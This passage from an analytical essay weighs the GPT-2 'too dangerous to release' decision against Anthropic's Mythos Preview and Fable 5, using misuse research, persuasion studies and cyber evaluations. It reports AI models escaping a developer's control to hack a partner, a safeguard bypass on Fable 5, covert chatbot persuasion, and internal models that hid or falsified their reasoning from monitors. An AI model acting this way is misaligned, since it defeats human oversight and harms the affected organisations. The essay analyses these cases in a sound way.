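Mowshowitz largely agreed with releasing models step by step, at least for now, but thought OpenAI was drawing the wrong lesson from GPT-2. AI is improving exponentially, he argued, so people who refuse to act until they can see the harm will act too late. If people remember only that OpenAI "looked silly", without understanding exactly why its decision was a mistake, they will be badly placed when a model really is dangerous. He accepted that the answer to what GPT-2 would do turned out to be "nothing". But nobody knew that when critics demanded the full model immediately, and he thought the point of releasing in steps was to find out while OpenAI could still turn the model off.

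That last point does not fit GPT-2 well. OpenAI published the weights at every step and could not switch off copies that people had downloaded. It could only choose not to publish the next size. Elsewhere in the same essay, Mowshowitz says that developers can be bolder with closed releases than with open ones because they have better options if something goes wrong.

His argument from exponential growth is a good reason not to treat GPT-2's harmlessness as proof that later models are safe. It helps less in deciding which model to hold back, since people could have used it against every release since 2019. Mowshowitz answers that iterative deployment works only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI left room for that in its 2025 statement, saying it might limit a risky future model to trusted users. It had done much the same with GPT-2, sharing the larger versions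 with research partners.

### When the danger is an incident

By July 2026, people were calling actual security failures hype, as they had with earlier warnings. After OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face hack, people on the social network Bluesky told the journalist Casey Newton that the story was a sales pitch. Newton replied in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which opens by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that also warns about AI's dangers.

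Newton called the marketing theory "ridiculous". OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had broken into a partner's systems, and the company had failed to notice for several days. Law enforcement was involved. Newton compared the sceptics to people who say climate scientists are "in it for the money". The comparison is weak, because climate scientists don't sell the thing they warn about and OpenAI does. The incident itself is a much better reply, because a company that wanted to advertise its models would have safer ways to do it than hacking a partner and admitting it hadn't noticed.

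He took a narrower version of the charge more seriously, that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a real security failure as proof of how capable its models are. But he doubted that the benefit would outweigh the risk of having a model it couldn't control. The failure might also delay OpenAI's work, because its own safety rules require it to halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has suitable safeguards. Safety experts thought the attack showed such ability, but OpenAI did not answer when Newton asked whether the rule applied.

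Newton's reply does little to help defenders of the GPT-2 decision. Hugging Face, a separate company, had detected the intrusion itself, so outsiders didn't have to rely on OpenAI's word that something had gone wrong. In February 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had only a forecast of what other people might do with its model.

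## What the evidence says about the points in dispute

Critics and defenders of the GPT-2 decision disagree partly about facts, namely whether the harms OpenAI listed in February 2019 occurred and how much a false alarm should count against the next warning. There is now a fair amount of evidence on both questions.

### Misuse of GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a longer report by OpenAI staff and outside partners, describes the search for misuse during the staged release. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, for spam and phishing among other things, but OpenAI found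 no sign that anyone was writing code to do so. These people also seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by the May release.

Monitoring public forums mostly detects amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. But they concluded that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought", which is a fairly clear admission that part of the February warning was too strong.

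The monitoring also ended too early to settle the dispute. It covered the nine months before OpenAI published the full model, although the Brown students' copy was available from August. The misuse that Jack Clark acknowledged in 2024 mostly came later, with better models. Defenders can't claim that withholding GPT-2 prevented the harm, because anybody could download it from November 2019 onward.

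### Whether GPT-2 could fool people

OpenAI had better evidence for its claims about how GPT-2's text could affect readers. It reported in August that, in an early experiment by Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. However, a person had selected the better GPT-2 articles. For a second study, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions of GPT-2, all from the first sentence of a report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Software removed advertisements and other unwanted text, but nobody selected the best stories. About 200 people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was.

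On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the medium model scored 6.07, the half-size model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the half-size and full models was not statistically significant, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Since the half-size model was already public, the result also means that withholding the full model for the last three months achieved little on this measure.

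Some readers noticed inaccuracies in their story but still called it plausible. Another objected that the story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author. Few people would have considered that possibility in 2019, so the result might not hold today.

Detection software did better than readers, but not well enough for practical use. OpenAI's simplest detector, which counted words and pairs of words, was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's text and 74% on the full model's (guessing would score 50%). A stronger detector, built on another language model, identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. The requirement is so high because of the volume of text to be checked. A detector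 that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people.

### The Idaho experiment

In October 2019 Max Weiss tested one of the feared uses on a real government website. Idaho had asked for federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, and the public could comment online. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss trained GPT-2 further on 18,896 comments from earlier consultations of the same kind. The model produced about 179,000 new comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant, and used a program to submit them from an old laptop over four days.

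Weiss's fake comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the consultation received. The website seems to have blocked the laptop sending them after 897 submissions, but Weiss got the rest through using servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. In a survey, 108 people who had passed a short test on easier examples tried to tell the fake comments from the others. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. Weiss told the agency which comments were fake and withdrew them when the consultation closed.

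This supports Eric Zelikman's prediction that GPT-2 would suit fake grassroots campaigns. Hand-picking the comments makes the model look a little better than it is, but reading two comments to keep one is not much work for a campaign.

The experiment does little to defend OpenAI's decision, though, because Weiss used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published on the first day. Withholding the larger versions did nothing to prevent this kind of abuse, and testing the small model on a similar task before February would have shown that. Cruder methods were also available. Weiss notes that simple search-and-replace programs had written more than 21 million of the 22 million comments in the 2017 net neutrality consultation, though those were easy to spot.

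### Fake text and persuasion by later models

People now use AI for political deception, but much of it is not text. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 cases and found political content in 71 of them. Fifty-eight cases misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or thought, most often through fake video or audio. A collection of known cases can't show how common such fakes are or whether they changed anyone's mind.

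Researchers have measured persuasion more directly, and the results have changed quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies and found AI about as persuasive as people on average. By June 2026 the best models had overtaken people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers nearly 19,000 conversations in which AI systems competed with champion debaters and professional canvassers, among others. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and raised more than three times as much for charity as the canvassers. Their advantage came from supplying a lot of information fast. Coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length.

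Researchers arranged those conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion that had to fit into ordinary chatbot use. The experiment assigned some of its 3,160 participants to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Chatbots can't make people sit through a political argument, so experiments that do probably overstate the danger to elections. Tadepalli likewise found no evidence of large persuasive effects outside studies.

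This evidence may not bear on OpenAI's list. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Fake news, impersonation and phishing are deceptions. A chatbot that wins an open argument is persuading people, and GPT-2 could not have held such an argument.

### What one false alarm is worth

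If GPT-2 counts as a false alarm, a small calculation shows how much it should lower trust in the next warning. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real laboratory.

Imagine two kinds of laboratory. One bases its warnings on evidence, and they prove right half the time. The other issues warnings for publicity, and they prove right one time in ten. An outsider who can't tell which kind a laboratory is, and thinks both equally likely, should give its first warning this chance of being right:

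0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The warning then turns out to be false. A publicity-seeking laboratory would produce that result 90% of the time and an evidence-based one 50% of the time, so the outsider should now suspect publicity more. The chance that the laboratory works from evidence falls from 50% to about 36%:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36

The chance that its next warning is right is therefore:

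0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.1 ≈ 0.24

One false alarm lowers the figure from 30% to about 24%. The drop is small because, on these assumptions, honest laboratories often raise false alarms. Five in a row would lower it to about 12%, so a critic who can list many warnings that really failed has a much better argument than one who mentions only GPT-2.

Evidence about the new model can easily outweigh the laboratory's record. If outside testers got a result ten times as likely when the warning is right as when it is wrong, the probability that the warning is right would rise from 24% to about 76%. Without the earlier false alarm, the same result would have raised it from 30% to about 81%. The false alarm therefore lowers the final estimate by about five points, much less than the more than fifty points the test adds.

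The calculation is probably too harsh on OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, because it treats every warning as a definite prediction and OpenAI had said it was unsure. It also assumes that the warnings about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview came from the same laboratory, but Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview.

### The evidence for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said on 7 April that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wrote that "we do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but it gave access to eleven partners, such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software,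 so they could fix flaws before other models caught up.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". The press supplied it, as it had for GPT-2, but this time the phrase was closer to what the company said. By May, Anthropic was saying that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

Anthropic also published scores on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the difference "solid incremental progress" and pointed out that the ability was not new. Researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit most of the known flaws they gave it, and Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 found more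 than 500 unknown ones. Newport also cited experiments in which small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis as Mythos Preview. He thought it sensible to discount almost everything AI companies claim until somebody independent has checked it.

The small-model comparison is the weakest part of this argument. As a reader pointed out under Newport's post, the experimenters had given the small models the faulty code, often with hints, while Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was also much wider for exploiting flaws than their CyberGym scores suggest. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that, on a test using flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Those are Anthropic's figures, however, and Newport cited a researcher who observed that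 the Firefox attack required turning off some of the browser's protections.

Newport's demand for independent checks was reasonable, and the British government's AI Security Institute could meet part of it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute thought the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-protected one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute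 tested in May, finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one in three of ten.

Anthropic said in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly always from one of six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious in those projects. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. The model often overrated how serious a flaw was, but the reviewers still confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws, which is too many to dismiss as a publicity stunt. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox after testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with Opus 4.6.

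All this confirms what Anthropic said about the model's ability. Anthropic's forecast of severe consequences for economies and public safety is harder to check, because the company withheld the model from the people who might have used it to cause them.

### Release, suspension and return

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the company now trusted its safeguards. Separate programs screened for risky requests about hacking or biology and passed most of them to a weaker model. A version with fewer restrictions, Mythos 5, went only to vetted partners. Nolan added that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier, so it had a commercial reason both to boast of a powerful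 product and to release one.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around the safeguards. It argued that such a narrow weakness should not lead to a recall, because no laboratory could release a new model under that standard.

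Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

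The order counts against the theory that alarming claims are free advertising, since Anthropic lost its newest product for more than two weeks because the government took the danger more seriously than the company did. But it doesn't prove that the April warning was right. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government reacted to something older models could also do.

### GPT-2 and Mythos compared

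| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the announcement | Writing samples and language-test scores | Thousands of software flaws and hacking-test scores |
| Outside checks | Reader surveys and misuse research over the following months | Government tests and reviews by security firms within weeks |
| Harm feared | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam | Attacks on important software |
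| Time to public release | Almost nine months | Nine weeks, as Fable 5 |
| Form of release | Full weights, with no restrictions | Online service that blocks risky requests |

The largest difference between OpenAI's case and Anthropic's is the evidence. OpenAI showed that GPT-2 could write, but the misuse it warned about was hypothetical, whereas Anthropic could point to software flaws that the software's makers then confirmed and fixed.

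The type of harm also affects what a delay can achieve. In 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that fake news has no manufacturer who can fix it. Developers can fix software flaws, so each week of restricted access to Mythos Preview could lead to repairs. But by 22 May, they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Fable 5 came out less than three weeks later, and its release depended much more on the filters than on finished repairs.

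OpenAI eventually gave everyone the same model it had withheld, and could not have taken it back. Anthropic released a restricted service, which it was able to switch off within hours of the government's order. The shorter wait before Fable 5 therefore doesn't mean the April warning was a false alarm.

### The warnings of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, rather than a company announcement. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. They also said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. The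 headline, "models too powerful to ever release", goes further than the article, in which some insiders think the problem can be solved and others want the companies to stop training new models.

Outsiders can't test these models, so for now the claim depends on anonymous testimony, much as the GPT-2 warning depended on OpenAI's word. The claim is harder to dismiss as marketing, because several of the employees said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and the companies would be unlikely to advertise that. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

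The feared harm has changed as well. In 2019 OpenAI worried about what people would do with GPT-2, a risk that keeping the weights private at least addressed. These employees worry about what the models themselves might do, including inside the companies that built them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."
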